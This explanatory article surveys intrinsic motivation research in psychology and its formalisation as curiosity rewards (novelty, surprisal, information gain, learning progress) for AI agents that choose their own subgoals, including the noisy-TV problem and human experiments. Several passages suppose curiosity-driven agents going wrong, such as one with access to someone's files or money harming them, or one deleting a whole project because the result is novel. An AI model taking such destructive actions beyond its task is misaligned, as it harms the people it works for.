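# Human intrinsic motivation research and AI agents that set their own subgoals

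## Goals, subgoals and intrinsic motivation

Intrinsic motivation is doing something for the interest or satisfaction it offers, not for a separate reward. Psychologists began studying it around 1950 because laboratory animals kept exploring and solving puzzles even when doing so got them nothing they needed. From the early 1990s, computer scientists and roboticists wrote versions of the idea as formulas, so that a machine could calculate how interesting a situation was and act on the result. Some AI agents (programs that take a series of actions towards a goal) now use such formulas to choose their own tasks. Determining whether the resulting goals are ones people would want an agent to have is a separate and harder problem.

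### Where a goal comes from

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget once put a rattle in the hands of a four-month-old. When the baby moved, the rattle swung into view and made a noise. The noise excited the baby into moving more, which made more noise. Oudeyer and Smith (2016) retell the episode in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process* because the infant knew nothing about rattles beforehand and ended up with a goal.

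A goal is a represented outcome that an agent tries to bring about and against which it judges its success. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, define the word in nearly the same way, and they note that computer scientists often use it more loosely for whatever quantity a program optimises. Under the stricter definition, the noise becomes a goal only partway through Piaget's episode. The baby's first jerks of the arm made a noise unintentionally. Some shakes later, the baby was trying to make the noise, and a silent rattle would have been a failure.

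*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) describes a software counterpart, an agent built on a language model, which is a neural network that has learned to continue text. The agent acts in Little-Zoo, a toy world made entirely of words. At every step it reads a description of its surroundings and an instruction, which is its goal, and responds with an action. A simple check returns 1 if the situation satisfies the instruction and 0 if it doesn't.

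A subgoal is a goal that an agent pursues because it expects doing so to help it achieve another goal. If the baby drops the rattle, getting it back becomes a subgoal of making the noise. If an instruction in Little-Zoo calls for combining two objects, getting hold of one of them is a subgoal. Molinaro and Collins describe two ways an agent can arrive at subgoals. It can learn from experience that a certain state tends to come before success, until that state acquires a value of its own. It can also plan, and so adopt a subgoal it has never tried.

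Goal selection means choosing among goals that are already available, while goal generation means inventing new ones. The baby generated the goal of making a noise, since nobody had offered it. When the same baby later passes over a cloth to get at the rattle, it is selecting a goal. Gaven and colleagues' agent only selects among goals the researchers supplied, including new ones they introduced partway through training in one experiment. They describe the agent as autotelic, a word for agents that generate, select and pursue their own goals, but it does only the last two.

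A person's goal affects what they attend to, which actions they consider and which outcomes they count as good. Molinaro and Collins imagine two skiers on the same slope who differ in all three ways because one is looking for friends and the other is racing a slalom. In most learning experiments, though, the experimenter assigns the goal, so psychologists know much more about how people pursue goals than about how they come to have them.

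### Interest without a payoff

Richard Ryan and Edward Deci set out the standard definitions in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (2000). People are intrinsically motivated when they do something for the satisfaction of doing it, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for a separate outcome.

The difference between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is easy to confuse with the difference between internal and external causes. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan distinguish the two with the example of a child doing homework. A child who works to escape punishment has an extrinsic motive that comes from outside. A child who works in the hope of landing a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to the job. Only the child who enjoys the maths is intrinsically motivated. Oudeyer and Kaplan also describe a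 child who loves tennis, doesn't much like cycling, and cycles to the court. The cycling is extrinsically motivated because it is a means to playing tennis, which the child enjoys for its own sake. Any subgoal is likewise extrinsically motivated insofar as the agent pursues it only for the sake of something else.

Motives are often mixed. An amateur painter may paint because she loves painting and also because she wants the picture to be beautiful. This is one reason Molinaro and Collins prefer to describe motivation as a spectrum.

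The leading theory of motivation in the 1940s, developed by Clark Hull, traced behaviour to four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. In Hull's account, an unmet need produces a state of arousal called a drive, and an animal repeats whatever has reduced it. *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019) collects experiments that were hard to explain this way. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze. Monkeys learned to solve problems when the only reward was a chance to look around. In 1950 Harry Harlow became the first scientist to use the term "intrinsic motivation", in a report on rhesus monkeys and mechanical puzzles. One puzzle had six catches, clasps and levers that the monkeys had to work in the right order. *Knowledge and surprise* (Nagel, 2023) quotes Harlow's remark that their learning curve looked just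 like that of animals working for food or water.

Hull's defenders suggested that novelty makes animals anxious and exploring relieves the anxiety, but frightened animals explore less. They also suggested that animals learn to explore because exploring sometimes turns up food, but animals start exploring soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn this. Other researchers proposed new drives to explore or to manipulate objects. These drives do not come from a bodily deficit, and exploring does not obviously reduce them, so the proposal abandoned most of what Hull had meant by "drive".

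In *Curiosity and Exploration* (1966), the psychologist Daniel Berlyne recalled that the early demonstrations of exploratory behaviour had somewhat unsettled the motivation theories of the day. He argued that exploration depends above all on properties that attract an animal's attention, such as novelty, surprise and complexity. Each involves comparing what the animal perceives now with what it has met before, what it expected, or what else it perceives at the same time, so a rattle, for example, is novel only to someone who has not had one.

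In a 1959 paper, the Harvard psychologist Robert White argued that people and animals take satisfaction in producing effects and in becoming more capable, and named this tendency effectance motivation. Shaking a rattle is a good example, since the noise doesn't provide food. The paper was so far outside the prevailing theories that Ernest Hilgard, a historian of psychology, dated the end of motivation as a field to its publication, according to Ryan and colleagues, who think it was closer to a beginning.

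### Reinforcement learning and intrinsic reward

Researchers mostly build either idea into a machine using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016) describe its parts in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*. The state is the situation as the agent registers it, including anything it holds in memory. An action is something the agent can do in that state. The reward is a number that depends on the state and the action, and the term doesn't imply pleasure. The policy, usually written π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Learning adjusts the policy to increase the reward the agent can expect in future.

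Reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it, so the agent estimates the value of an action in a given state, which is the total reward it can expect in the long run. When a reward comes, the agent revises its estimates for the earlier steps. It also has to try actions that don't currently look best, or it may settle into a mediocre routine. Trying actions at random works well enough when rewards are common, but in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* the first reward is a key at the end of a precise route over ladders and ropes. Nagel cites an estimate that random play reaches the key once in 500,000 attempts.

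An intrinsic reward gives such an agent something to learn from in the meantime. It is a number that the agent computes from its own experience and learns to maximise, with no outside task needed. A simple version pays more for states the agent has seldom visited. As Oudeyer and Smith note, researchers use these signals in two ways: as a bonus that helps the agent find a task's reward sooner, or as the main reward in its own right. A common recipe covers both:

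*r* = *r*(task) + β · *r*(intrinsic)

The designer picks β, which sets how much curiosity counts. Remove the task term and curiosity is all that remains.

So far the agent has had one fixed goal, defined by its reward. An agent with many goals needs a goal-conditioned policy π(*a* | *s*, *g*), which takes the goal *g* as an input alongside the state *s*. The same description of Little-Zoo can then lead to different actions under different instructions. The reward also depends on the goal, since a situation that satisfies one instruction may not satisfy another. Gaven and colleagues measure competence on a goal as the probability that the agent achieves it within a set number of steps, and train for the highest average competence across all goals, weighted equally.

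In this arrangement, a goal selector picks what to attempt, and the policy then picks the actions. In Gaven and colleagues' system, the intrinsic signal steers the selector towards goals on which the agent's competence is changing. It doesn't affect what counts as success, which the researchers fixed when they wrote the instructions and the check.

### Signals about knowledge and signals about competence

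Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, sorted the available formulas into families, and later surveys still use their main division between knowledge-based and competence-based signals. Knowledge-based signals are based on the difference between what the agent predicted and what it observed, while competence-based signals use the difference between a goal the agent set itself and the outcome it achieved. The division follows Berlyne and White fairly closely.

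Novelty, prediction error and information gain belong to the knowledge family. Learning progress can belong to the knowledge or the competence family, depending on whether the agent tracks its predictions or its performance. Oudeyer and Kaplan classed empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will observe, as knowledge-based, although control seems closer to White's idea of competence. They also described a smaller "morphological" family, which compares signals arriving at the same moment, such as the sight and sound of a moving rattle, and involves neither goals nor learned expectations.

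Someone can have knowledge of a thing without the competence to control it. A child may know exactly when the street lamps come on but be unable to switch them on or off. An agent that seeks better predictions might watch the lamps for a while, but one that seeks competence would soon look for something it could control.

Oudeyer and Kaplan, following Berlyne, count a signal as intrinsic only if it does not depend on what the agent's inputs mean. A robot that looks for surprises of any kind qualifies, but one that looks for energy does not, because its reward depends on one particular input standing for energy. A single formula can therefore work for rattles, vocal sounds and text worlds, but it cannot distinguish a useful surprise from a harmful one, which bears on whether such signals could specify good goals. If an agent's predictions about a toy and about a stranger's passwords improve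 at the same rate, a signal that rewards improvement will give the same reward for both.

### What a theory of goal choice is for

A theory of how people choose goals might help to train an agent, guide it while it works, or evaluate the goals it has chosen. Each use requires quite different evidence.

The theory can be useful for training even if it is not true of people. The method works if an agent that practises whatever it is getting better at ends up with more skills. Steering a deployed agent is more demanding. A pointless or destructive experiment in Little-Zoo harms no one, but an agent with access to someone's files or money can harm that person by satisfying its curiosity. Judging an agent's choices requires an alignment target, the standard that an AI system's goals are supposed to meet, and a description of human behaviour does not supply one without further argument. Molinaro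 and Collins's account may well describe how people select goals, but it is not a model for agents to copy, because it also covers compulsive drug-seeking, in which the drug boosts the reward, the reward raises the value of the goal, and the person chooses the same goal again.

Findings about how people freely choose goals may carry over poorly to deployed AI agents. Most experiments on learning assign the goal, but studies of goal choice mostly offer people several activities and observe which ones they take up. Most deployed agents are assigned a task, such as repairing a program, and decide only on the steps, such as which file to read or whether to write a test first. A curiosity bonus can still speed up the agent's search. But an interesting subgoal that does not help with the repair is a mistake for the agent, though it would not be for a person at play.

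AI agents now choose their own steps through long stretches of work. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate from the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.6, released early in the year, had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours. The margin of error ran from about 5 hours to 66, but nobody spells out every step of even a five-hour job. METR's November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models' judgement about what is worth doing lags behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

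## Novelty, surprise and information gain

Researchers use the word "curiosity" for at least four different quantities. An agent can seek out what it has rarely encountered, spread its time evenly over everything it can reach, look for events it failed to predict, or look for events that change its beliefs. These often coincide, since a new toy is usually unfamiliar, surprising and informative. They differ when something is unpredictable but there is nothing to learn from it, and many curious agents have got stuck on such things.

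### Four formulas and a coin

Suppose a child has three things in front of her. One is a rubber duck that has squeaked all 98 times she squeezed it. Another is a toy she has never seen, which may or may not squeak. The last is a coin her brother keeps flipping. She has watched 98 flips, and 49 came up heads.

Count-based novelty depends only on how often she has met each thing. A common formula is

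novelty(*s*) = 1 / √*N*(*s*)

where *N*(*s*) is the number of times the agent has been in state *s*, including the present visit. The new toy scores 1. The duck and the coin, on their 99th appearance, both score about 0.1.

The entropy of visited states measures how evenly an agent has spread its time:

*H* = −Σ *d*(*s*) log₂ *d*(*s*)

*d*(*s*) is the share of its time that the agent has spent in state *s*, and the sum runs over all states. If the child has divided her attention equally between the duck and the coin, *H* is 1 bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. *H* would reach its maximum, about 1.58 bits, if all three objects had equal shares. An agent that maximises entropy therefore heads for the new toy, much as a novelty-seeker does. But once the shares are equal, it has to keep revisiting all three objects, even the dull duck, to keep them equal,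 whereas a novelty bonus shrinks for every object as the visit counts grow.

Prediction error is the gap between what the agent expected and what it observed. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, start from a version called surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

Surprise is large when the agent gave a low probability to the state *s*′ that followed its action *a* in state *s*. In practice the agent computes the squared distance between the predicted and the actual next state, ‖*f*(*s*, *a*) − *s*′‖², which ranks events in the same order as surprise if the prediction errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

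Information gain is how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

information gain = Σ *p*(θ | *D*) log₂ [ *p*(θ | *D*) / *p*(θ) ]

In this formula, each θ is one of the agent's hypotheses about the world, *p*(θ) is the agent's belief in that hypothesis before seeing the data *D*, and *p*(θ | *D*) is its belief afterward. For the child, the hypotheses are the possible rates at which a toy squeaks or a coin lands heads.

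To put numbers on the example, suppose the child estimates probabilities by counting, starting as if she had already seen each outcome once. Suppose also that the next squeeze of either toy produces a squeak and the next flip comes up heads.

| | Novelty | Entropy of attention after this look | Surprisal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar duck | 0.10 | 1.00 bits | 0.014 bits | 0.00007 bits |
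| New toy | 1.00 | 1.04 bits | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Flipped coin | 0.10 | 1.00 bits | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |

Surprisal is the same for the new toy and the coin, although the child learns about forty times as much from the toy. If the toy keeps squeaking, it will eventually score the same as the duck on every measure, while the coin will still yield one bit of surprisal on the thousandth flip.

Novelty seems to handle the coin correctly, but only because the example treats "the coin" as a single state. If the child instead treats the last ten results as the state, there are 1,024 possible states, and she can have seen at most 89 of them in 98 flips. The coin then looks new almost every time. Any count therefore depends on someone first deciding which situations are the same.

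Novelty can also occur without surprise. *Novelty is not surprise* describes people who head for places they have rarely visited even when they are certain how to get there.

### Infants and intermediate surprise

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, used the counting rule from the example above to model what infants expect. They showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes. A screen repeatedly rose and fell, revealing either a familiar object, such as a toy truck, or nothing. The probability that the object appeared was fixed within each sequence and ranged across sequences from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five percentage points. A sequence ended when the infant looked away for a full second.

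Infants were most likely to look away from events with very low or very high surprisal, and least likely at around 1.25 bits, the surprisal of an event with a 42% probability. The effect was small and barely statistically significant in the first experiment (*p* = 0.049), but considerably larger in a second, in which 30 infants watched objects pop out of three boxes. In the second experiment, the model's fit improved further when it also tracked which object tended to follow which.

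Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid wasting attention on what they already know and on what they cannot know. The first claim fits the data well. The second is harder to derive from surprisal, because a fair coin yields one bit on every flip, which is close to the level infants prefer. Some of the sequences were in effect coin flips, with the object appearing at random half the time. An infant who sought only moderate surprise would keep watching these sequences, even though the next event could not be predicted.

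In other experiments, infants learned best at different levels of novelty. Twomey and Westermann (2017), in *Curiosity-based learning in infants*, cite one in which newborns learned from highly predictable sequences but not from less predictable ones, and another in which ten-month-olds learned a category best when each picture differed as much as possible from the last. They point out that such studies define novelty by properties of the display and don't account for what each infant already knows.

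Information gain depends on what the infant already knows, so it falls as the infant learns. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which eight-month-olds watched a shape appear in the middle of a screen and then in one of four corners. Depending on the sequence, it went to its usual corner 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. Before a sequence starts, each corner has an estimated 25% chance. If one appearance raises the estimate for that corner to 40% and lowers the others to 20% each, the surprisal is 2 bits but the information gain is only about 0.08 bits. Information gain predicted looking time better than surprisal or the sequence's overall predictability did, though both also mattered.

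de Boer and colleagues then tested 60 of the children at three and a half. Those whose looking had followed information gain more closely as babies tended to have higher IQ scores. Nearly all came from families with a university or higher vocational education, and a correlation of this kind cannot show that curiosity raised the scores.

### Separating the new from the uncertain

A child who reaches for a new toy may want it because it is new or because she doesn't know what it does. Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) separated these two motives with a treasure hunt in *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*. The 122 participants, aged 8 to 27, searched for gold coins hidden by imaginary creatures. Each of the ten rounds had a different creature and three hiding places, and on each of 15 turns the player chose between two of the three. After the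 first round, two of the places were familiar from earlier rounds and one was new. Players knew that each creature had its own favourite places, so at the start of a round they were as uncertain about the familiar places as about the new one.

The researchers measured uncertainty as the variance of the player's estimate of finding a coin:

uncertainty = αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)]

where α is the number of coins found in that place plus one, and β is the number of failures plus one. It drops from 0.083 before any search to 0.019 after five coins and five failures. They put novelty through the same formula, with α as the number of times the player had seen the place plus one, and β fixed at one.

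When two places offered nearly the same expected payoff, players chose the more novel one 58.7% of the time and the more uncertain one 46.2% of the time. The preference for novelty hardly changed with age, at 59.1% for both children and adolescents and 58.3% for adults. Older players chose the more uncertain place less often, with rates of 52.7% for children, 48.9% for adolescents and 41.9% for adults. Children were slower when they chose an uncertain place, so they evidently noticed the uncertainty and were not put off by it.

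This goes against the idea that children explore more because they like new things more. It does not show that adults dislike information, because the uncertainty here was about payoff, and rounds of only 15 turns left little time to profit from learning where the coins were.

In *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom-Up Manner*, Gao and Sloutsky (2025) argue that a new option always carries some uncertainty unless the experimenter removes it. In their first experiment, 30 four-year-olds, 32 five- and six-year-olds and 32 adults collected coins from several options, one of which changed colour on every turn. The four-year-olds chose the changing option 58% of the time and the best-paying option 18% of the time, while adults chose them 16% and 74% of the time. This experiment may not have removed the uncertainty, because a child might reasonably think that a new colour means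 a new payoff.

The second experiment showed 30 four-year-olds, 30 five- and six-year-olds and 34 adults exactly how many coins each option would pay before they chose. One option always showed a new cartoon animal and paid about 2 coins, while the best option always showed the same animal and paid about 20. Four-year-olds still chose the new animal 42% of the time, compared with 18% for five- and six-year-olds and 7% for adults. The researchers then hid the animals and payoffs behind squares whose colours never changed, so the children could remember which square hid a new animal but couldn't see it until they had chosen. Four-year-olds then chose that option 21% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random choice among four options.

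That drop counts against the idea that the children wanted information. Choosing the square would have shown them an animal they had never seen, whereas in the earlier phase they could already see the animal before choosing. Gao and Sloutsky conclude that the sight of something new captures young children's attention, and that four-year-olds have trouble shifting it. They did not track the children's eye movements, so the role of attention is an inference. The hidden phase also always came second, so some children may have lost interest in new animals by then.

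Adults liked novelty in the treasure hunt but ignored it here, probably because of the price. In the treasure hunt, they used novelty to choose between places of about equal value, while here choosing the new animal cost them around 18 coins each time.

### The noisy-television problem

If an agent in a maze is rewarded only for its own prediction error, every room is rewarding at first because every room is hard to predict. As the agent's model improves, its errors in nearby rooms shrink, and so does the reward there. This pushes the agent towards unfamiliar rooms, as intended.

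Suppose one room of the maze has a television, and the agent has a button that switches it to a random channel. With eight equally likely channels, no model can do better than assign each a probability of one in eight. Every press therefore yields log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprisal, no matter how many times the agent has pressed the button. The rest of the maze becomes more predictable as the agent explores it, so it yields less and less reward. Eventually the television yields more reward than anywhere else in the maze, and the agent learns to stay there pressing the button.

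More training does not stop an agent rewarded for surprise from seeking out randomness. Burda and colleagues note that even with a perfect model of its world, the agent's average reward would equal the entropy of what happens next, so it would seek out the most random thing available. An agent also keeps making prediction errors where nothing is random if its model is too simple to learn a pattern or if it sees only part of its situation.

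"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" tested agents in a nine-room maze with a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. An agent that learned from that reward alone never found the room, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically ended up reaching it every time. Adding a television and a button to change its channel slowed the curious agents drastically, though some still learned the route with enough training.

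People can behave somewhat similarly. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had adults click through a network of 61 images to find three prizes worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. One branch led to 50 images that followed one another at random and contained no prize. Each person had to reach a prize five times, and the researchers rigged the network so that it was always the same prize. Among the 57 people analysed, those whose prize was worth 2 francs kept entering the random region, with no sign of a decline over the last four rounds. Some of those who had already found the 4-franc prize also went there, although no better prize existed.

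A model that sought novelty fitted these choices better than models that sought surprise or information gain. An ideal seeker of information gain would have lost interest in the random images. But the people with the 2-franc prize had a good reason to search somewhere, and the random region showed a series of different pictures, which is more like flipping through channels than watching static. Modirshanechi and colleagues treat their model, which has about 30 parameters, as a summary of behaviour and do not claim that it describes how people think.

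Information gain fits the infants best and novelty fits the adults best, but this difference can't safely be attributed to age, because their tasks also differed. The infants sat and watched, while the adults were searching for money. *Novelty is not surprise* suggests that people asked to draw an accurate map of such a network might well seek out uncertainty instead of novelty.

### Why the escapes can fail

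Rewarding information gain solves the television problem in theory. Each press teaches the agent a little less about how often each channel comes up, so the reward shrinks towards zero. The information gained from the child's coin falls in the same way, from 0.28 bits on the first flip to 0.007 on the 99th. An agent that could compute information gain exactly would stop watching after it had learned that the channels are random.

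Computing it exactly means keeping a probability for every hypothesis and updating all of them after every observation. That is easy for a coin. For an agent that sees through a camera it is close to hopeless, and Hou and colleagues describe the available approximations as expensive and hard to scale. Designers therefore use cheaper substitutes:

- **Disagreement.** The designer trains several models and rewards the agent for the variance of their predictions. The models disagree where data are scarce. Given enough television, they all settle on the same average picture and the reward disappears.
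- **Subtracting the noise.** The agent also learns to predict how noisy each situation is, and deducts that from its prediction error.
- **Ignoring what the agent can't affect.** The model predicts only those features of the scene that depend on the agent's actions. This removes a television playing across the room, but an agent holding the remote control gets hooked again.
- **Counting visits.** According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this reliably avoids the television in small grid worlds, but it is not feasible where there are very many unique states.

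Disagreement and noise subtraction work only after the agent has watched the noise long enough to recognise it. Hou and colleagues measured how much noise reduced exploration in a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. Then they added an action that froze the car and filled its sensors with random numbers. Coverage fell from 91% to 61% for disagreement and from 33% to 13% for noise subtraction. It fell from 91% to 13% for the method that ignores what the agent can't affect, as expected, because the agent itself triggers this noise.

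Their own method, which rewards improvement in prediction, fell only from 77% to 67%. But its results varied widely over the five runs, and without noise it covered less ground than the disagreement method. Even if a reward signal is immune to noise in the long run, an agent trained with it can still waste a large part of a training run on noise.

An agent can also get stuck without a television. Hadi's *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)* describes a talk in which Keller, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, showed a simulated swimmer trained on prediction error alone. The swimmer stays in place twitching its joints and never approaches a ball it could play with. Its body is always within reach and always slightly unpredictable, so twitching produces enough prediction error that the swimmer gains nothing by learning to swim to the ball.

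Keller did not get lifelike behaviour from signals that cope with noise either. When experimenters hold a young zebrafish still in a virtual current, so that its swimming has no effect, the fish alternates between bursts of effort and giving up. Simulated fish trained on prediction error, disagreement or learning progress each settled into one fixed habit, such as swimming flat out for the whole session or doing nothing. Keller reproduced the alternation by giving the agent a fixed memory of how its native environment behaves and rewarding changes in the mismatch between that memory and its present surroundings. The fish's motivation seems to depend on the environment it came from, which none of the four formulas includes.

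### Interesting goals and worthwhile goals

Prediction error can look like a surprisingly good guide to worthwhile goals when judged by results. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games without showing them the score. With the best choice of features, the curiosity-driven agents outscored random play in about three quarters of the games. Another agent completed 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* through curiosity alone.

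"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" suggests that curious agents score points because game designers use new sights to lead players towards the objective. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, every hit leaves a more complicated pattern, so an agent looking for surprise also scores points. The agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had already seen many times. If the games had shown something new after each death, the same reward would have encouraged the agents to die. In some games, the curious agents did worse than random play.

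The people who built the games supplied the values in these results. None of the four formulas separates useful outcomes from harmful ones. Better estimates would not change that, because even exact information gain measures only how much the agent learns. For example, an agent that memorises a telephone directory gains information with every entry, even if the entries are useless.

These signals can still help an agent that sets its own goals. Novelty can guide exploration when no reward is in sight, and information gain also indicates when to stop, which prediction error cannot do. For an agent repairing a program, novelty would favor opening a file it has never read, which may be a sensible subgoal. But novelty would also favor deleting the whole project, since that leads to a state the agent has never visited. An agent that followed prediction error might endlessly rerun a test that passes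 and fails at random, which is an example of the noisy-TV problem.

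## Learning progress and whether people follow it

Learning progress is the rate at which performance or prediction on an activity improves. It is about zero for a test that always passes, and also for a test that passes and fails at random, because an agent never gets better at predicting the result. So in principle, an agent that follows learning progress avoids both things it has already mastered and the noisy television.

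According to *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025), the idea of following learning progress began as a practical way to make machines learn on their own and only later became a hypothesis about the human brain. Several teams have since reported that adults and young children do this. The strength of their evidence depends partly on how they measured learning progress, because a rate of improvement is hard to estimate, even from a complete record of someone's answers.

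### Why a learner might follow it

Suppose a student has a limited number of hours to divide among several subjects. Her total score is

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ *b*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ)

where *b*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ) is her competence in subject *i* after *t*ᵢ hours of study and *w*ᵢ is how much that subject matters. One more hour on subject *i* adds roughly *w*ᵢ × d*b*ᵢ/d*t*ᵢ. The slope d*b*ᵢ/d*t*ᵢ is her learning progress. If all the subjects matter equally, she should spend the next hour on the one where she is improving fastest.

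If a learner always picks the subject in which she is improving fastest, her choice depends on the shape of her learning curves. If her competence *b* climbs steeply at first and then levels off, following 1 − e^(−α*t*), the slope is α(1 − *b*). This is greatest at the start, so she should always take up the subject she knows least. If the curve is S-shaped, with a slow start and a steep middle, the slope is α*b*(1 − *b*), which peaks when she is half competent. She will then prefer subjects that are neither too easy nor too hard. That would explain why people are most curious about a trivia question when they are moderately confident of the answer, a common finding that *The Curious U* sets out to account for.

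When learning follows an S-shaped curve, a beginner makes hardly any progress at first, and if she goes by progress alone, she may quit before the steep part. Following progress greedily produces a near-optimal schedule only under certain assumptions, chiefly that each additional hour brings less progress than the one before.

Theories of learning progress also tend to leave out the weights, meaning how much a person cares about each skill. Suppose an hour of practice adds 2 points to the student's French and 4 to her juggling, and she cares ten times as much about French. Under the full formula she would practice French, but if only learning progress counted, she would practice juggling. An agent that used learning progress to choose subgoals for someone would need another source for the weights.

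### Estimating progress from right and wrong answers

The most influential human experiment is the one that Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, describe. For each activity, they looked at a person's last 15 attempts and calculated two quantities:

percent correct (PC) = correct answers in the last 15 attempts / 15

learning progress (LP) = | share correct in the first 10 of those 15 − share correct in the last 9 |

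The two parts overlap by four attempts, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of the change counts. Here is how three activities might score:

| | Attempts 1–6 | Attempts 7–10 | Attempts 11–15 | PC | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 6 right | 4 right | 5 right | 100% | 0 |
| Improving | 3 right | 3 right | 5 right | 73% | 0.29 |
| Random | 4 right | 2 right | 2 right | 53% | 0.16 |

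To turn these scores into choices, Ten and colleagues gave each activity a utility and assumed that people choose activities with higher utility more often:

*U*ᵢ = *w*(PC) · PCᵢ + *w*(LP) · LPᵢ

*P*(*i*) = exp(τ*U*ᵢ) / Σ exp(τ*U*ₖ)

The weights and τ, which sets how closely choices track utility, differ from person to person. With τ = 10, someone who cares only about progress, with a weight of 0 on percent correct and 1 on progress, picks the improving activity 76% of the time, the random one 20% and the mastered one 4%. Someone drawn only to errors, with weights of −1 and 0, picks the random activity 87% of the time.

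The random activity still scores 0.16, although there is nothing to learn. Short runs of coin flips differ by chance. If the 15 attempts fell into separate windows of 7 and 8, the standard deviation of the difference between them would be

√(0.25/7 + 0.25/8) ≈ 0.26

The overlap in the published formula brings the standard deviation down to about 0.17. Because the formula also discards the sign, a coin flip has an average learning progress of roughly 0.14, about half the score of the improving activity in the table. A longer window would reduce the noise, but slowly. Getting the standard deviation down to 0.05 would take two separate windows of 200 attempts each, and by then most learners would have mastered the activity or given up on it. *The Curious U* describes this as a trade-off between noisy estimates and ones that arrive too late to be useful.

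Researchers also disagree about whether the sign of learning progress should count. Someone whose score on an old skill drops from 90% to 60% has something to relearn, but a signed measure would steer her away from it. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for ignoring the sign. They cite an experiment in which people gave exploratory responses 5% of the time while a task was stable and 40% of the time three or four trials after it changed. In another experiment, by Sayalı, Heling and Cools, people worked on sums of varying difficulty, and absolute progress explained their behaviour and pupil size better than signed progress. But ignoring the sign also gives people a reason to keep guessing coin flips, because every lucky or unlucky streak counts as absolute progress, whereas signed progress averages out to zero.

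Chartouny and colleagues point out that learning progress has no standard formula, and they ask for experiments that compare the candidate formulas on the same task. Until someone runs those experiments, two research teams can both report that people follow learning progress while defining it differently.

### Four families of monsters

Ten and colleagues recruited 400 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept 382 after dropping those who nearly always gave the same answer. Everyone received one dollar, however well they did. On each turn, a player chose one of four monster families, saw a member of it and guessed which of two foods that monster liked.

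In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined the food. In the next, they differed in two features but only one mattered. In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on two features in combination. In the last family, the computer picked the food at random every time. Players had to try each family 15 times and could then play whichever they liked for 250 turns.

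The researchers asked 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families, and warned them of a test at the end. The other 186 had no goal beyond finishing the 250 turns. The two groups divided their time quite differently:

| | Easiest | One irrelevant feature | Two features combined | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to learn | 20.6% | 19.3% | 23.2% | 36.9% |
| No goal given | 33.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% | 23.4% |

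The people who were trying hardest to learn spent the most time on the one monster family in which there was nothing to learn. They had some reason to do this, because the instructions said only that a monster's appearance "might predict" its food. If the family had been learnable, working on it would have been as sensible as revising your worst subject before a test.

The people preparing for the test also learned more overall. If mastery means 13 correct answers out of 15, 88 of the 196 (45%) mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 (28%) who had no goal. In both groups, the people who mastered all three tended to choose activities that were moderately difficult for them. Among the rest, those preparing for the test had mostly chosen activities that were too hard, while those with no goal had mostly chosen ones that were too easy.

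The researchers then fitted their choice model to each of the 365 people who had mastered at least one family. They compared versions with percent correct alone, learning progress alone, and both, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The version with both scored best for 71% of the people preparing for the test and 74% of the rest. Adding a term for how familiar each family was did not remove the effect. An earlier conference paper, *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, also found that mixtures of signals fit people's choices better than any single one.

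A better fit means that learning progress helps predict what someone will choose, but the person may be avoiding it, because the weight can be negative. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on learning progress was 0.06 among those preparing for the test and 0.08 among the others, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both groups. Many people must therefore have leaned away from activities on which their scores were changing. People monitor learning progress, as the paper's title puts it, but they respond to it in different ways.

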